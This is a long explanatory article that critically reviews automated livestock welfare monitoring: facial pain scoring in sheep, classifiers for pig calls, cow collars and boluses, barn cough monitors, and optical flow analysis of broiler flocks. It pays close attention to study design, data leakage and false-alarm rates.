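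Software can classify the whole picture, or it can first find particular points or parts of the face and work from those. The second approach discards much of the irrelevant background, which helps when there are few pictures to learn from. *Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Neurology*, a 2026 review, reports accuracies of about 77% for systems using the second approach in cats and about 65% for whole-image networks.

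*Sheep Facial Pain Assessment Under Weighted Graph Neural Networks* (Noor, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that scores pain in sheep from parts of the face. An object detector draws boxes around parts such as the ears, eyes and nose, and assigns each to one of nine expressions, such as "ears flat" or "eyes partly closed", with a pain level of 0, 1 or 2. The next stage treats these expressions as points in a network, called a graph, and links two points if the parts are close together on the face or have similar pain levels. Over several rounds, the model adds up the values of each point's neighbours and uses learned weights to update that point's value. It then sorts the points into clusters, takes a weighted average of the pain levels in each cluster, combines the clusters and rescales the result to a score from 0 to 100.

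As a simplified example, suppose the ears score 2, the eyes score 1 and everything else scores 0. If the model groups the ears and eyes in one cluster and the rest in another, with equal weights, the cluster averages are 1.5 and 0. They add up to 1.5 out of a possible 4, or 37.5 on the final scale. A person using the original five-item scale would give the same face 3 out of 10. Because the model's score depends on how it groups and weights the facial changes, 37.5 doesn't mean that the sheep has 37.5% of the worst possible pain.

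Noor and colleagues' headline accuracy of 92.71% comes from the training pictures; accuracy on the test pictures was 91.96%. Only about half of the detector's boxes were correct, and it found only 56% of the facial parts. The graph stage can use only the detector's output, so the full system seems unlikely to be right 92% of the time on ordinary footage. The team trained the system on 80% of the pictures, tested it on the rest, and reported no test on a new flock. Lambs, half-hidden faces and ears tucked under horns all caused errors. The accuracy figure also measures agreement with labels that people assigned from the pictures, and the study had no separate evidence of which sheep were in pain.

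*Clinical interpretation of body language and behavioral modifications to recognize pain*, a 2025 review, describes software that detected cows' faces associated with lameness, mastitis, womb infection and approaching calving, with an average precision of 83%. The faces were labelled by diagnosis, so the software may have learned to recognise a sick cow whether or not she is in pain. A system that used raw video of goats' faces distinguished animals in pain from pain-free ones with only 60% accuracy. The same review reports that software has outperformed human experts at recognising pain in sheep. Such a comparison needs a reference other than the experts' own scores, such as whether the sheep had just had surgery.

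Other researchers have automated only one part of the task. *Automated Cattle Head and Ear Pose Estimation Using Deep Learning* is about tracking the position of a cow's head and ears, since ears that point forward suggest little or no pain. A person can at least check ear position against the video.

### Nineteen situations in a pig's life

Researchers who study calls usually describe an emotion by its valence, which is whether it is pleasant or unpleasant, and its arousal, which is how strongly it activates the body. A piglet running to its mother and a piglet struggling in someone's hands may both be highly aroused, but their emotions have opposite valence. Pigs mostly grunt in neutral or pleasant situations and scream or squeal in unpleasant ones, although the same type of call can occur in both.

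*Classification of pig calls produced from birth to slaughter* (Briefer, Sypherd and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to classify calls by valence. Five research groups in several European countries pooled more than 38,000 recorded calls. The team selected 7,414 clear ones from 411 pigs in 19 types of situation, including nursing, huddling, reunion with other pigs, isolation, fighting, castration and slaughter.

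The team labelled each situation positive or negative by what they call "intuitive inference". They called a situation negative if pigs avoid it and it would reduce an animal's chances of survival or reproduction in nature, and positive if pigs seek it out and it would improve those chances. They then gave every call the label of its situation. If the situation was "nursing", for example, the squeal of a piglet shoved off a teat by a littermate would count as positive. The researchers suggest that they may have mislabelled some of the odd calls in their results.

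They tried two methods. The simpler one used four measurements of each call: its length, how fast its loudness fluctuated, whether its energy lay in high or low frequencies, and how noisy or tone-like it was. This method identified the valence of 85.2% of the calls used to build it, but only 61.7% of other calls, where chance was 50.5%. The second method turned each call into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other, and gave it to a type of neural network developed for photographs. The network identified the correct valence for 91.5% of calls and the correct situation, out of 19, for 81.5%.

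About 69% of the calls were negative, so a program that always answered "negative" would be right 69% of the time. The network's 91.5% is clearly better, but the network had an advantage it would not have on a new farm. The researchers split the calls at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, without keeping each pig's calls together. With an average of 18 calls per pig, a typical pig had a better than 99% chance of having calls in both sets. The researchers also reported the accuracy of whichever version of the network did best on the test calls, which pushes the figure up a little further.

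When Briefer and colleagues mapped how the network grouped the calls, those from reunions fell into separate clusters. Two research groups had recorded reunions, and their methods may have produced different calls, or the network may have picked up differences in background noise between their recordings. After further checks, the team concluded that noise probably hadn't affected the classification.

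### Results on unfamiliar animals

In *Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior* (August 2026), Yaghoubi and Haselbeck used a different network on the same collection of pig calls. No pig they could identify had calls in both the training set and the test set. The network correctly identified the situation in which the call was made for 59.4% of the test calls. It scored 39.7% on a measure that weights rare and common situations equally.

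The drop from 81.5% is not purely the effect of new pigs, because the two studies also used different networks and slightly different sets of calls and situations. The new study did not test valence, which is an easier task. The network often confused restraint with castration and isolation, but all three are negative, so these errors would not matter to someone who only wanted to know whether the pig was in a bad situation. The test was still lenient in one respect, because the training set may have included calls from test pigs. About a third of the recordings had no usable information about which pig had made them, and all of these went into the training set. All six recording teams in the dataset also contributed to both the training and test sets.

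In *Machine learning algorithms can predict emotional valence across ungulate vocalizations*, Lefèvre, Sypherd and Briefer (2025) did test whether a model could predict valence in new individuals. They used 3,181 contact calls, which animals make to keep in touch, from cows, sheep, goats, pigs, wild boars, horses and Przewalski's horses. Their labels were better supported than those in the 2022 study, because earlier experiments had checked the situations behind them against the animals' behaviour and, for the domestic species, physiological measurements. They also left out extreme situations and balanced high and low arousal so that the model couldn't score well just by recognising agitation.

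Their model was right 89.5% of the time, but labelling every call negative would have been right about 81% of the time. The model correctly identified 126 of 168 positive calls and 683 of 736 negative ones, a balanced accuracy (the average of the two success rates) of 84%. That is a good result for animals that were not in the training data. However, the researchers chose the split between training and test animals partly because the model did well on it, so accuracy would probably be lower on a new set of animals.

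For *Hierarchical Acoustic Encoding Distress in Pigs*, Nääs, Pereira and colleagues (2026) recorded 40 pigs on a commercial farm in Brazil under six conditions that they set up themselves: normal, hunger, thirst, cold, heat and pain. To cause pain, a handler squeezed the pig around the middle more firmly than in ordinary restraint. When tested on pigs it had not been trained on, their model had a balanced accuracy of 61% across the six conditions, where guessing would give 17%. It identified 83% of the pain recordings but only 46% of the normal ones. It labelled the other 54% of normal recordings as some form of distress, often thirst.

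This experiment also shows how a model can rely on context instead of sound. The researchers induced heat stress only in older pigs and cold stress only in younger ones, and they gave the model each pig's growth phase. It could therefore rule out heat stress in a suckling piglet without using the recording. When the team randomly shuffled the growth phases, performance fell more than when they shuffled any feature of the sound.

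The pig's identity explained only 2–3% of the variation in the main sound measurements, after accounting for its sex, growth phase and condition. But those were broad measurements such as loudness and pitch, and a network that works from full spectrograms has many more details it can use to recognise individual pigs.

Nicolaisen, Bollmann and colleagues (2025), in *Framework for Classification of Fattening Pig Vocalizations in a Conventional Farm*, recorded pigs in ordinary housing and sorted the sounds using expert knowledge and notes on what the animals were doing. They judged 59.7% of the sounds "positive/neutral" and 37.8% negative. This setting is closer to the conditions in which a farm would use such a system, but software trained on these labels couldn't distinguish a contented pig from one in a neutral state, because both share a label.

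### Separating a feeling from its surroundings

None of the four call-classifier studies above held out whole farms, so familiar rooms, microphones and handlers could still have helped their models. An even harder test would be to hold out a situation, for example by training a model on isolation and restraint and testing it on castration. The model should recognise castration calls as negative if it had learned something common to unpleasant experiences, but might fail if it had learned only the situations in its training data.

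These tests remove shortcuts, but a model could pass all of them by detecting fear or exertion that accompanies pain. A good experiment would use pain relief to separate these from pain. It would compare piglets castrated with and without an effective painkiller, piglets handled in the same way but not cut, and piglets given the drug without surgery, in case it makes them sleepy and changes their faces. If the score rose after castration and fell with pain relief, while the drug had little effect on uncut piglets, pain would be the most natural explanation.

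To test a pain scale with a painkiller, researchers first need to know that the drug works. Sheil and Polkinghorne (2020), in *Optimal Methods of Documenting Analgesic Efficacy in Neonatal Piglets Undergoing Castration*, write that there is no simple "gold standard" for measuring pain in newborn piglets, so researchers must use a range of measures. This can look circular, because researchers are testing a doubtful scale with a doubtful drug, and testing the drug with other doubtful measures.

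Several imperfect signs of pain can together support a conclusion that none could support alone, provided that they fail for different reasons. Suppose that 10% of animals are in pain, and that each of three signs (a grimace, a change in the call and guarding of a wound) is three times as likely in an animal in pain as in one that is not. The odds of pain start at 1 to 9. One sign raises them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If the signs are independent apart from their link to pain, all three together multiply the starting odds by 27, to 27 to 9, a probability of 75%.

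In some studies of sheep, grimace scores agreed with physiological measures. The 2025 review of facial pain scales describes ewes with mastitis that had higher grimace scores, more of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood, and cooler eyes, ears and noses. In another experiment, grimace scores rose after tendon surgery, and heart rate rose by 23%.

The signs in these examples are not independent, though. Fear can raise both cortisol and heart rate, and may also change the face, so three signs of general stress may be little better evidence than one. Evidence is more persuasive when it includes something specific to pain, such as the animal protecting the injured part or improving after a local anaesthetic. Even then, we are inferring that the animal feels pain, as we do with human babies.

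### What has reached farms

Briefer and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, as far as they knew, no precision livestock product for pigs could assess whether the animals' emotions were positive or negative. None of the later studies of faces or calls described here reports a product on sale or a trial in which farmers acted on its alerts. Most of the pig-call studies used short, clean clips or close recordings (Nääs and colleagues held the microphone about 20 centimetres from the pig), while a microphone in a barn also picks up fans, echoes and dozens of animals at once. On open pasture, a camera rarely gets a clear view of an animal's face.

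The microphone systems used outside the laboratory have simpler tasks, such as detecting coughs or high-pitched stress calls. Detecting only pain would also be simpler than sorting calls into six conditions, but the rarer pain is, the larger the share of pain alerts that would be false. Nääs and colleagues' model was right in 83% of the cases it labelled as pain, in a dataset where 21% of recordings came from pigs in pain. If only 1% of recordings came from pigs in pain and the error rates stayed the same, about 16% of its pain alerts would be correct.

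## What do wearable sensors reveal about illness and stress?

Wearable sensors measure a cow's behavior much more accurately than they identify illness or stress. Under good conditions, collars and tags record feeding and rumination (chewing the cud) nearly as well as a person watching a video. But when researchers followed up 102 mastitis alerts on German dairy farms, farm staff found visible mastitis in only 40 cases. Stress is even harder to measure because play and mating cause much the same physical reactions as fear.

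### From movement to minutes

Most collars, ear tags and leg tags contain an accelerometer, which produces a voltage that changes with acceleration along three axes, as Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Wearable Sensors-Based Intelligent Sensing and Application of Animal Behaviors*. The accelerometer also registers gravity, so a leg tag gives one steady reading when a cow stands and another when she lies down. Each step adds a spike to the signal, and chewing during rumination moves a collar slightly and regularly. Software divides the signal into short windows, often of four to ten seconds, labels each with a behaviour, and calculates the minutes per day spent on each behaviour.

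Battery life limits how much a device can record. The collar described in *Design Considerations, Field Validation and Perspectives of a Low-Power Wearable Sensor Collar* (Nikolopoulou, Agiomavriti and colleagues, 2026) takes 32 readings over about ten seconds, sends a summary by radio and then sleeps, repeating this every two and a half minutes. It therefore samples the cow's movement about 7% of the time, which is enough to estimate how long she lies down but will miss most brief events, such as a stumble.

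A rumen bolus is a capsule that a cow swallows and that stays in her forestomach. It typically measures temperature about every ten minutes, and some boluses also measure movement or acidity. Rumen microbes turn feed into acids, so a long spell of low pH suggests that the cow has eaten too much quickly fermented feed, such as grain. The temperature readings need some interpretation, since a large drink of cold water can lower them for three hours or more.

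### When a cow departs from normal

Cows usually ruminate for 400 to 600 minutes a day, according to *Association of Rumination Time with Metabolic Imbalance and Milk Quality Traits* (2026). With so wide a range, most alert systems compare a cow with her own recent past. A simple version of the calculation is:

departure = (today's value − her usual value) ÷ her usual day-to-day variation

Suppose a cow usually ruminates for 560 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 30, but today ruminates for only 440. That is 4 standard deviations below her own average, which is very unusual for her. If the group averages 500 minutes with a standard deviation of 60, the same 440 minutes is only 1 standard deviation below the group average and would go unnoticed.

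A cow's baseline is less useful when something affects the entire herd. *Wearable Collar Technologies for Dairy Cows* (2025) describes a study in which rumination fell once a heat and humidity index passed a certain level, so many cows may depart from their baselines at once on a hot day. Software can subtract the group's average change to avoid excessive alerts, but it will then miss shared problems such as spoiled feed. A baseline also includes the effects of any pain the cow was already in when she got her collar.

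A health index combines deviations from normal in several measures, such as rumination, activity and temperature, into one number. It can reveal an illness that changes each measure only slightly. However, two cows with the same index may have quite different problems, and manufacturers often keep secret how much weight each measure gets.

### How well do sensors recognise behaviour?

The single-accelerometer systems in Ding and colleagues' table identify basic behaviours such as grazing, walking, resting and ruminating with 81% to 99% accuracy, though the studies used three to 27 animals each. Noseband sensors, which register the pressure of the moving jaw, also do well. In one test, the rumination times they recorded correlated with direct observation at 0.91 to 0.96.

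Sensors can be much less accurate on a different species or in a different setting. Gomes da Silva, Kadoguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Precision and Accuracy of a Cattle Behavior Sensor*, fitted a cattle collar to 20 ewes and compared its output with 24 hours of video per ewe, first in a pen and later at pasture. In the pen, the collar's average error for rumination was close to zero, although it could be wrong by 18 minutes in a single hour. At pasture, it counted almost 11 minutes too many per hour. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the video, the collar scored 0.75 for rumination in the pen and only 0.14 at pasture. For feeding, it scored 0.91 in the pen and 0.80 at pasture.

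The pasture setting may not fully explain the weaker results, because the ewes had been shorn before the summer pen test but had more wool between the sensor and the skin during the winter pasture test. The collar also sometimes slipped round the neck in both settings. Collars are the most commonly marketed position for accelerometers on dairy cows, yet *A Systematic Review on Commercially Available and Validated Sensor Technologies* found few validation studies of them.

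### How well do they recognise disease?

A sensor can measure behaviour accurately and still be only a modest test for disease, as is the case with ketosis. Ketosis occurs mostly in early lactation, when a cow puts more energy into her milk than she can eat and breaks down body fat to make up the difference. Vets detect it with a blood test for a substance called BHB. Rumination often falls two to four days before BHB rises, so a collar that tracks rumination could in principle give an early warning.

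Many healthy cows also have spells of little rumination. In *Influence of Subclinical Ketosis in Dairy Cows on Ingestive-Related Behaviours* (2020), rumination times were under 20 minutes in 64% of cases among cows with subclinical ketosis, which has no outward signs, and in 33% of cases among healthy cows. An alert threshold of 20 minutes would therefore have a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 67%. If one cow in five had ketosis, only about a third of the alerts would be correct. A more accurate sensor would hardly help, because the healthy cows really did ruminate that little.

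*Application of precision livestock farming* (Sani, van der Voort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 151 sensor systems for dairy cows, including milk sensors and cameras as well as wearables. For metabolic disorders such as ketosis, sensitivity ranged from 57% to 93%. The only study that also reported specificity found 71% sensitivity and 47% specificity, which is only slightly better than guesswork. For mastitis, an infection or inflammation of the udder, sensitivity ranged from 26% to 98%. One setup that combined leg, ear and neck tags with a bolus and a milk meter raised very few false alarms (99.8% specificity) but detected only 38–53% of cases. Newer algorithms have brought little improvement, and Sani and colleagues ask whether natural variation between animals now limits accuracy.

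Some of the high accuracy figures come from circular tests. In *Supervised machine learning approaches for early detection*, Girdauskaitė, Grigė and colleagues (2025) trained software to sort cows into four groups: healthy, subclinical ketosis, subclinical mastitis and clinical mastitis. It classified 36 of 42 test cows correctly, or 86%. But the researchers had defined the groups mainly by rumination time and the milk's fat-to-protein ratio and cell count, all measured by the same sensors that supplied the software's data. The software may have done little more than reproduce the researchers' own cut-offs.

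The German field test used a more independent reference. In *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System*, Pries, Nankemann and colleagues (2026) followed up alerts from smaXtec boluses. The company's software looks for departures from each cow's own temperature baseline and also considers her activity. Staff on nine farms examined the flagged cows and sent milk samples to a laboratory. Of the 102 alerts, 21 involved cows that already had clinical mastitis, meaning visible changes in the milk or udder, and another 19 involved cows that developed it within four days. The positive predictive value was therefore 39%, compared with the 80% the researchers had assumed when planning the study. It ranged from 0% to 100% between farms, though no farm contributed more than 23 alerts. Since nobody systematically examined the cows without alerts, the study can't show how many cases the system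 missed.

Some of the 62 alerts counted as false may have been useful. Staff gave painkillers or antibiotics to 39 of these cows, which could have prevented visible signs, and other cows may have had subclinical mastitis. In five of the eight severe cases, the alert came before the farmer could diagnose the disease. But fever has many causes, and some udder infections don't produce a fever. Pries and colleagues cite an experiment in which cows developed a fever after exposure to a component of *E. coli* cell walls, but not after exposure to one from a different group of bacteria, so a temperature sensor will probably detect some infections much more readily than others.

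Lameness affects daily habits even less. Mondini, Ncho and colleagues (2026), in *Early signs of lameness in dairy cows*, looked back at records for 67 cows on one Italian farm and found that lying time rose by 8–11% in the days before staff noticed the problem. The cows lay down for an average of 700 minutes a day, so the increase was roughly 56 to 77 minutes, less than half the standard deviation of their daily lying times (162 minutes). Before detection, cows in their first lactation took fewer steps but older cows took more, so an alert for low activity could miss the older cows.

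Neupane, Aryal and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating machine learning algorithms to predict lameness in dairy cattle*, tested whether software could identify lame cows from leg accelerometer data in a Colorado herd. Their best model detected 60% of cases that needed hoof treatment, with a specificity of 99%. Only a few dozen cows needed treatment, all in the same herd. The data covered the 30 days before trimming and the 30 days after, so this was not a real test of early warning. None of the models could reliably distinguish infectious from non-infectious lameness.

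### Why excitement can look like distress

Catching and holding a pig to take blood raises its level of the stress hormone cortisol within minutes, so measuring cortisol this way can cause the stress that researchers want to detect. *Cortisol in Saliva, Urine, Feces, and Hair* (Kovács, Orbán and colleagues, 2026) reviews the alternatives to blood sampling in pigs, each of which covers a different period. The table compares them with the heart and temperature measures that wearables can provide.

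| Measure | Period it reflects | Continuous on a farm? |
|---|---|---|
| Cortisol in saliva | Minutes | No |
| Cortisol in urine | Time since the animal last urinated | No |
| Cortisol breakdown products in faeces | Time taken to pass through the gut | No |
| Cortisol in hair | Possibly weeks to months | No |
| Heart rate variability | Seconds to minutes | Rarely practical |
| Temperature from a bolus | Current temperature, except after drinking | Yes |
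| Skin temperature from a collar | Current temperature, affected by weather | Yes |

A pig can give a saliva sample without being held by chewing on a rope, but if several pigs share the rope, the sample reflects the group. Hair would be convenient for measuring long-term stress, but repeated doses of a hormone that triggers cortisol release did not raise cortisol in pigs' hair. Cortisol also has no reliable normal range. In one study of six farms, only four of 29 blood samples fell within the usual benchmark for pigs, which could mean that most of the pigs were stressed or that the benchmark is wrong. Kovács and colleagues recommend using cortisol to compare groups, not to diagnose individual animals.

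Long-term stress doesn't always raise cortisol. *Low plasma cortisol and fecal cortisol metabolite measures* (2017) describes studies in which cortisol rose in pigs exposed to noise but stayed the same or fell in cattle kept in isolation. An animal with a normal cortisol reading may therefore still be coping poorly.

High readings are also ambiguous. According to *Zoo Animal Welfare Assessment* (2023), stress responses reflect how aroused an animal is, not whether the experience is pleasant or unpleasant. They rise during play and mating as well as when an animal runs from a dog, because all three require extra energy. To interpret a high reading, someone has to know what the animal was doing.

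Heart rate variability, a measure of how much the time between heartbeats varies, has the same weakness. A common way to calculate it is to square the differences between neighbouring intervals, average the squares and take the square root. For intervals of 800, 830 and 790 milliseconds, the differences are 30 and −40, which gives about 35 milliseconds. *Utilizing vocalizations to gain insight into the affective states of non-human mammals* (2024) describes a study of goats in which variability fell when the animals were more aroused, but did not differ between pleasant and unpleasant situations.

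Heart rate variability is also hard to record. If a sensor misses one beat, two intervals merge into one and distort the result, so the electrodes need good contact with the skin. Physical activity also affects variability. *Non-invasive physiological indicators of welfare in dairy cows* (2026) analysed data only from resting cows. The cows had three days to get used to a chest belt, and each was recorded once a week. In *Effect of an Ad Libitum Milk Supply During the First Three Weeks* (2025), researchers sheared patches of the calves' coats, glued electrodes to the skin and held them in place with a belt. They removed the equipment an hour after moving the calves to new housing, before other calves could chew it. *Validation and design of a wearable harness* (Betancourth–Chaves, Montoya–Zuluaga and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of recording heart rate variability remotely in grazing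 cows.

Temperature is much easier to record continuously, but it is not a specific measure of stress. It rises with fever, when the brain raises the body's target temperature, and with overheating, when the body can't lose heat fast enough. Oestrus, excitement and activity also affect it. Nikolopoulou and colleagues' collar measures temperature through a metal screw that touches the skin, so weather influences its readings too. From movement and skin temperature alone, a collar can't reliably distinguish stress from these other causes. Pastorelli, Iacono and colleagues (2026) reviewed 144 studies in *Integrating physiological indicators and Precision Livestock Farming* and concluded that physiological measures are most useful for interpreting what an animal does, rather than as welfare indicators in their own right.

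### What the devices do to the animals

Sensors can hurt the animals that carry them. Tuyttens and colleagues describe a location tracker for chickens that changed the birds' behaviour at first and later injured them. A new design solved both problems, but then red mites, which feed on birds' blood, colonised the wearable and the tag's casing, and the chickens needed frequent treatment against them. Researchers would have missed both the injuries and the mites in a trial lasting a few days.

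Meat chickens grow so fast that a comfortable strap soon becomes tight, and they can carry very little weight. *Monitoring Welfare of Individual Broiler Chickens* (2025) therefore compares attachment methods by how they affect the birds as well as by how long the sensors stay on. Ear tags can damage cattle's ears, and other animals may harass the wearer of a conspicuous device. *Biosensors in precision livestock farming in dairy production* (2026) notes that tags also fall out, which leaves gaps in the data. Someone then has to handle the animal again to replace them. A bolus avoids straps and piercings. Thermometers in the vagina or ear canal have seemed accurate, but Pries and colleagues report that the devices seemed to cause infections and worked only for limited periods.

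A wearable device that alters an animal's behaviour produces misleading data. If a heavy collar makes a ewe graze less, an accurate sensor will record less grazing, and the software may flag an illness she doesn't have. A comparison of animals with and without the device would reveal this effect if it included enough animals and lasted long enough. Tuyttens and colleagues point out that companies have little reason to pay for long trials whose results might delay a product.

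## How are pens of pigs and flocks of chickens monitored?

Farms with automated monitoring mostly measure pigs by the pen and chickens by the flock. A dairy cow is valuable enough to justify her own sensor collar, but a house of broilers (chickens raised for meat) may hold 20,000 birds that look alike and live for only five to eight weeks. As *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?* points out, farmers also set feed, lighting, medication and drinker height for the average bird, so a flock-level number fits the decisions they can make.

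A flock's average can look good even when a minority of its birds are suffering. Suppose that healthy broilers walk for 60 minutes a day, but 400 of the 20,000 birds in a flock have such painful legs that they walk for only 10. The flock average is 59 minutes, the same as if every bird were healthy and walked for 59. The Oxford biologist Marian Dawkins, who has spent years developing flock-level measures, objects to relying on them alone for the same reason. "It is individual animals that suffer and feel pleasure or pain," she says in Poultry World's *Active walking in broiler chickens*. Group measures work best for problems that many animals share, such as a contagious infection or foul air.

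### Counting coughs

Early cough detectors came from laboratory experiments in which researchers made pigs cough with a mist of citric acid. Their software compared sounds across nine frequency ranges and sorted them into two clusters, "cough" and "not cough". *Industry 4.0 and Precision Livestock Farming (PLF)* reports that it identified 92% of the coughs and that a later neural network reached 96.8%.

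SoundTalks, the best-known commercial system, uses microphones hung in the barn. Each one picks up sound within about ten metres and sends it to the company's servers, as *Minimum carbon dioxide is a key predictor of the respiratory health* explains. Software there separates coughs from other barn noise and counts them. Some studies report the result as a Respiratory Distress Index, the average number of coughs per pig in 24 hours. Others report a health score from 0 to 100, which the software calculates by comparing current coughing with the previous day's, using a formula the company keeps secret. The score is shown as green at 60 or more, yellow from 40 to 59 and red below 40, according to *Monitoring of Respiratory Disease Patterns in a Multimicrobially Infected Pig Population*.

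Alarms based on the distress index use statistical process control, a method from factory quality control. Like alerts from a cow's collar, they are triggered by a departure from a baseline. The baseline comes from the same room, so chronic coughing can come to count as normal.

Microphones have an advantage over a stockperson mostly because they can listen all day. In *Environmental Risk Factors Influence the Frequency of Coughing and Sneezing Episodes*, people counted coughs for five minutes per room, about five days a week. In a room of 500 pigs that each cough once a day, a person would hear one or two coughs in five minutes. If coughing doubled, they would hear three or four, and the difference could easily be chance. A microphone that picked up every cough would record a rise from 500 to 1,000 a day, including coughs at night when nobody is in the barn.

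It is much less clear how many days' warning this provides. *Artificial Intelligence for Automatic Monitoring of Respiratory Health Conditions* (2023) describes an experiment by Clavijo and colleagues with pigs infected with *Mycoplasma hyopneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. The distress index rose as the infection spread, but the first alert came 55 days after the initial infection. Tests had found the bacterium 27 days before the alert in pigs that the researchers had not infected. In a similar experiment by Poeta Silva and colleagues, the index rose but never triggered an alarm, even though pigs died on day 10. The review attributes the difference to group size, because the device is designed for large populations. That is plausible, since one pig with a minor throat irritation can double the day's total in a group of ten, so only a large change from normal is informative in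 a small group.

These delays are relative to laboratory tests, which can find an infection before any pig coughs, so the monitor might still have detected the illness before a stockperson would have. To measure the difference, researchers would need staff who can't see the monitor's score to record when they would have called the vet.

Pigs also cough for reasons other than respiratory disease. *Environmental Risk Factors* found that conditions in the barn affected coughing and sneezing on a farm free of respiratory disease. An alert caused by bad air is still useful, but a farmer who responds with antibiotics will have treated the wrong problem. Barn conditions can also distort experiments. In *Pilot Room-Level Acoustic and Physiological Monitoring of Respiratory Disturbance in Pigs* (2026), researchers exposed one room of pigs to *Klebsiella* bacteria and kept a second room as a control,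 with 40 pigs in all. The exposed room had more coughing, and a score that combined sound with physical measurements separated the two rooms from day 8. But with only one room of each kind, a difference in dust or ventilation could have contributed, and the researchers call for tests in more rooms and on commercial farms.

A cough monitor can detect an infection or irritant that makes many pigs cough. It can't identify the germ or the sick pigs, and it doesn't detect lameness, diarrhoea or hunger.

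### A sound trial with laying hens

British researchers are testing whether sound can reveal a wider range of problems in laying hens. FarmingUK's *AI trial listens for early welfare warnings in laying hens* (2026) reports that the egg company Noble Foods has started a two-year project with the technology firms AgriSound and Aviasenze, using funding from Innovate UK. The team is recording inside a free-range house in East Yorkshire and at one of Noble's barn facilities. Software looks for patterns in the hens' calls and activity, and the team will examine whether changes in these patterns indicate changes in health, behaviour or the environment.

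The August 2026 announcement of the system, nicknamed the "Happy-o-Meter", covers the partners, sites and aims. It gives no accuracy figures, alert threshold or reference standard, so nobody can yet judge the system. Two sites are also too few to separate the effect of housing from other differences between the farms, and microphones inside a free-range house will miss hens that are outdoors.

The idea has some basis in young chicks, which give loud, high-pitched calls when cold, hungry or alone and soft twitters when warm and in company. *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?* describes the two calls as easy for people and computers to tell apart. Adult hens in a noisy house are a harder case, and labelling their calls raises the same problem as labelling pigs' emotions.

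### Movement in a broiler house

Optical flow measures a flock's movement without identifying any birds. Software compares the brightness of each small patch of the picture from one moment to the next to estimate how fast things are moving there. The system developed by Dawkins and her colleagues divides each frame into 1,200 patches, measures them four times a second, and reduces the 1,200 speeds to four statistics.

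The mean shows how active the flock is overall, and the variance shows how much the speeds differ. Skew and kurtosis describe the shape of the distribution:

skew = average of [(speed − mean) ÷ standard deviation]³

kurtosis = average of [(speed − mean) ÷ standard deviation]⁴

The cube and the fourth power give extreme values great weight. Suppose a picture has 100 patches, ten with birds walking at the same speed and 90 with no movement. The skew is 2.7 and the kurtosis 8.1. If only two patches have walking birds, the skew rises to 6.9 and the kurtosis to 48. Broilers spend up to 90% of their time sitting, so a few walkers always stand out, but more so as walking becomes rarer. High skew and kurtosis may therefore be a sign that few birds in the flock walk much.

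*Technology and Poultry Welfare* describes an early study of 24 commercial flocks in which flocks with more movement had lower mortality. Flocks with higher skew and kurtosis had more deaths, worse gait scores (a person's grades for how well birds walk) and more hock burn (skin damage on the leg joint from contact with dirty litter). *Modern Technologies for Improving Broiler Production and Welfare* reports correlations from Dawkins's work of 0.42 to 0.48 for mortality and gait, and about 0.57 for hock burn. Squaring these correlations shows that each statistic accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in mortality and gait and a third in hock burn.

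There is reason to doubt the explanation based on walking. The group compared optical flow with the behaviour of birds on video and concluded that there was "no simple connection" between the two. The abstract of that study, *In search of the behavioural correlates of optical flow patterns*, reports a positive correlation between skew or kurtosis and the number of birds that walked for at least ten seconds, yet attributes high kurtosis to a shortage of such birds. *Increased activity in broiler chickens is associated with better feed conversion* (Donnelly, Ellwood and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study for a negative correlation, which the explanation requires. The positive sign may be an error, but anyone relying on the explanation should check it.

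The most striking claim is that movement in the first days of life predicts damage weeks later. Dawkins, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *Early warning of footpad dermatitis and hockburn in broiler chicken flocks*, filmed 50 flocks on one farm. On average, 52% of birds had footpad dermatitis (sores on the soles of the feet) at slaughter and 21% had hock burn. The best predictions came from day 4, before any damage was visible. For footpad dermatitis, the formula was:

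predicted % of birds affected = 94.58 − (31.88 × skew) + (2.81 × kurtosis)

A flock with a skew of 3 would have a predicted prevalence of 41% if its kurtosis were 15, and 55% if its kurtosis were 20.

This formula accounted for 23% of the variation between flocks. Guessing the farm's average for every flock would give a typical error of about 23 percentage points, and the formula reduces it to about 20.5. That is enough to help a farmer decide which house to check first or where to put extra litter, but not to forecast the result for a particular flock. Water use, body weight and deaths to date were even less useful on their own.

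The 23% figure is also probably optimistic. Dawkins and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of seven predictors for each of 12 days and judged them on the same flocks, so some of their apparent success may be luck. The minus sign in front of skew is another reason for caution, because high skew went with worse welfare in the earlier work. Skew and kurtosis had a correlation of 0.98 in Donnelly and colleagues' flocks. When two predictors are that closely correlated, a formula can give them large, opposite weights that depend on small differences between them, and those weights may not suit another farm.

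*Optical flow, flock behaviour and broiler chicken welfare* reports the same general relationship in 31 British and 43 Swiss flocks, where movement during the first four days already correlated with eventual mortality and hock burn. In *The benefits of smart farming* (2025), Dawkins, Ellwood and colleagues studied one farm in the EU and one in the United States. From day 2, combining camera data with ordinary farm records predicted every outcome more accurately than using either alone, according to Faunalytics' *How Smart Camera Technology Can Benefit Chickens And Farmers*. Cameras were especially useful in the first two days, when chicks drink so little that water meters are unreliable. On the EU farm, only about 2% of birds had hock burn and 3% had footpad dermatitis, so there was little for any system to predict.

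Mortality varied far more on the American farm, from 6% to 17% across 34 flocks. Donnelly and colleagues found that mortality had correlations of 0.39 with skew and 0.45 with kurtosis over the birds' whole lives. With so few flocks, the true correlation for skew could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.64. (The paper gives the lower limit as −0.058, which is inconsistent with its p-value of 0.023.) The farm also kept changing the lighting and the number of huts in the houses, which could have affected both movement and deaths. McDonald's co-sponsored the grant that funded the American work, and Dawkins sits unpaid on the company's chicken sustainability council.

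Each American house was 122 metres long and had two cameras, each covering a strip three metres wide. Together they probably filmed less than 1% of the floor, or around 160 of the 18,800 birds. Birds too lame to reach the feeders and drinkers might rarely appear on camera.

Optical flow can warn of widespread leg trouble, litter likely to damage feet or a weak batch of chicks, but it can't show which of these is the cause. An infection may make chicks sit still and also upset their guts, which wets the litter and damages their feet, or sick chicks may damage their legs by sitting too long. Optical flow also can't detect the 400 lame birds in the example above unless they change the overall pattern by more than the normal differences between flocks.

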